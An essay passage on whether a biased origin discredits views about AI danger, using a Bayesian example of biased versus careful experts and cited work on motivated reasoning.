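None of these designs would detect a wish that affects only a person's starting point. Little and Nunnari say that such a motive is nearly impossible to detect, because someone who has it responds to every piece of evidence just as someone who reached the same starting point without it would. They find this less worrying in the long run, since people with different motives will converge as information accumulates. It is more worrying for AI, where evidence is scarce and people's conclusions therefore depend mostly on where they started.

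### What a biased origin shows

Even if someone established that wishes shape one side's view of AI, that view could still be true. A person who distrusts a bridge only because they are afraid of heights may be right that it is unsafe. Hahn and Harris (2014) compare the ways psychologists use the word "bias" with its meaning in statistics, where a method is biased if its errors lean one way on average. A single estimate from such a method can still be exactly right.

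A bias can change how much a person's confidence should count with others. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous. A careful expert would call it dangerous 80% of the time if it was and 20% of the time if it wasn't, so hearing them call it dangerous should multiply your odds by four, raising your estimate to 50%. Another expert, because of their job and friends, would call it dangerous 80% of the time either way. Their verdict should leave your estimate at 20%. It shouldn't lower it, because a motive for calling AI dangerous isn't evidence that AI is safe. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who would call AI safe whatever the facts.

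Even then, only the expert's unsupported opinion loses its value. If the expert also gives an argument or publishes data, you can check those without knowing their motives. The *Nature* editorial suggested that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation. Price replies that decision-makers should ignore attacks on people's motives unless they bear on whether the advice is credible. When they do, the same standard has to apply to everyone, so a skeptic who dismisses safety researchers because of who pays them can't cite the confidence of engineers who own shares in an AI company.
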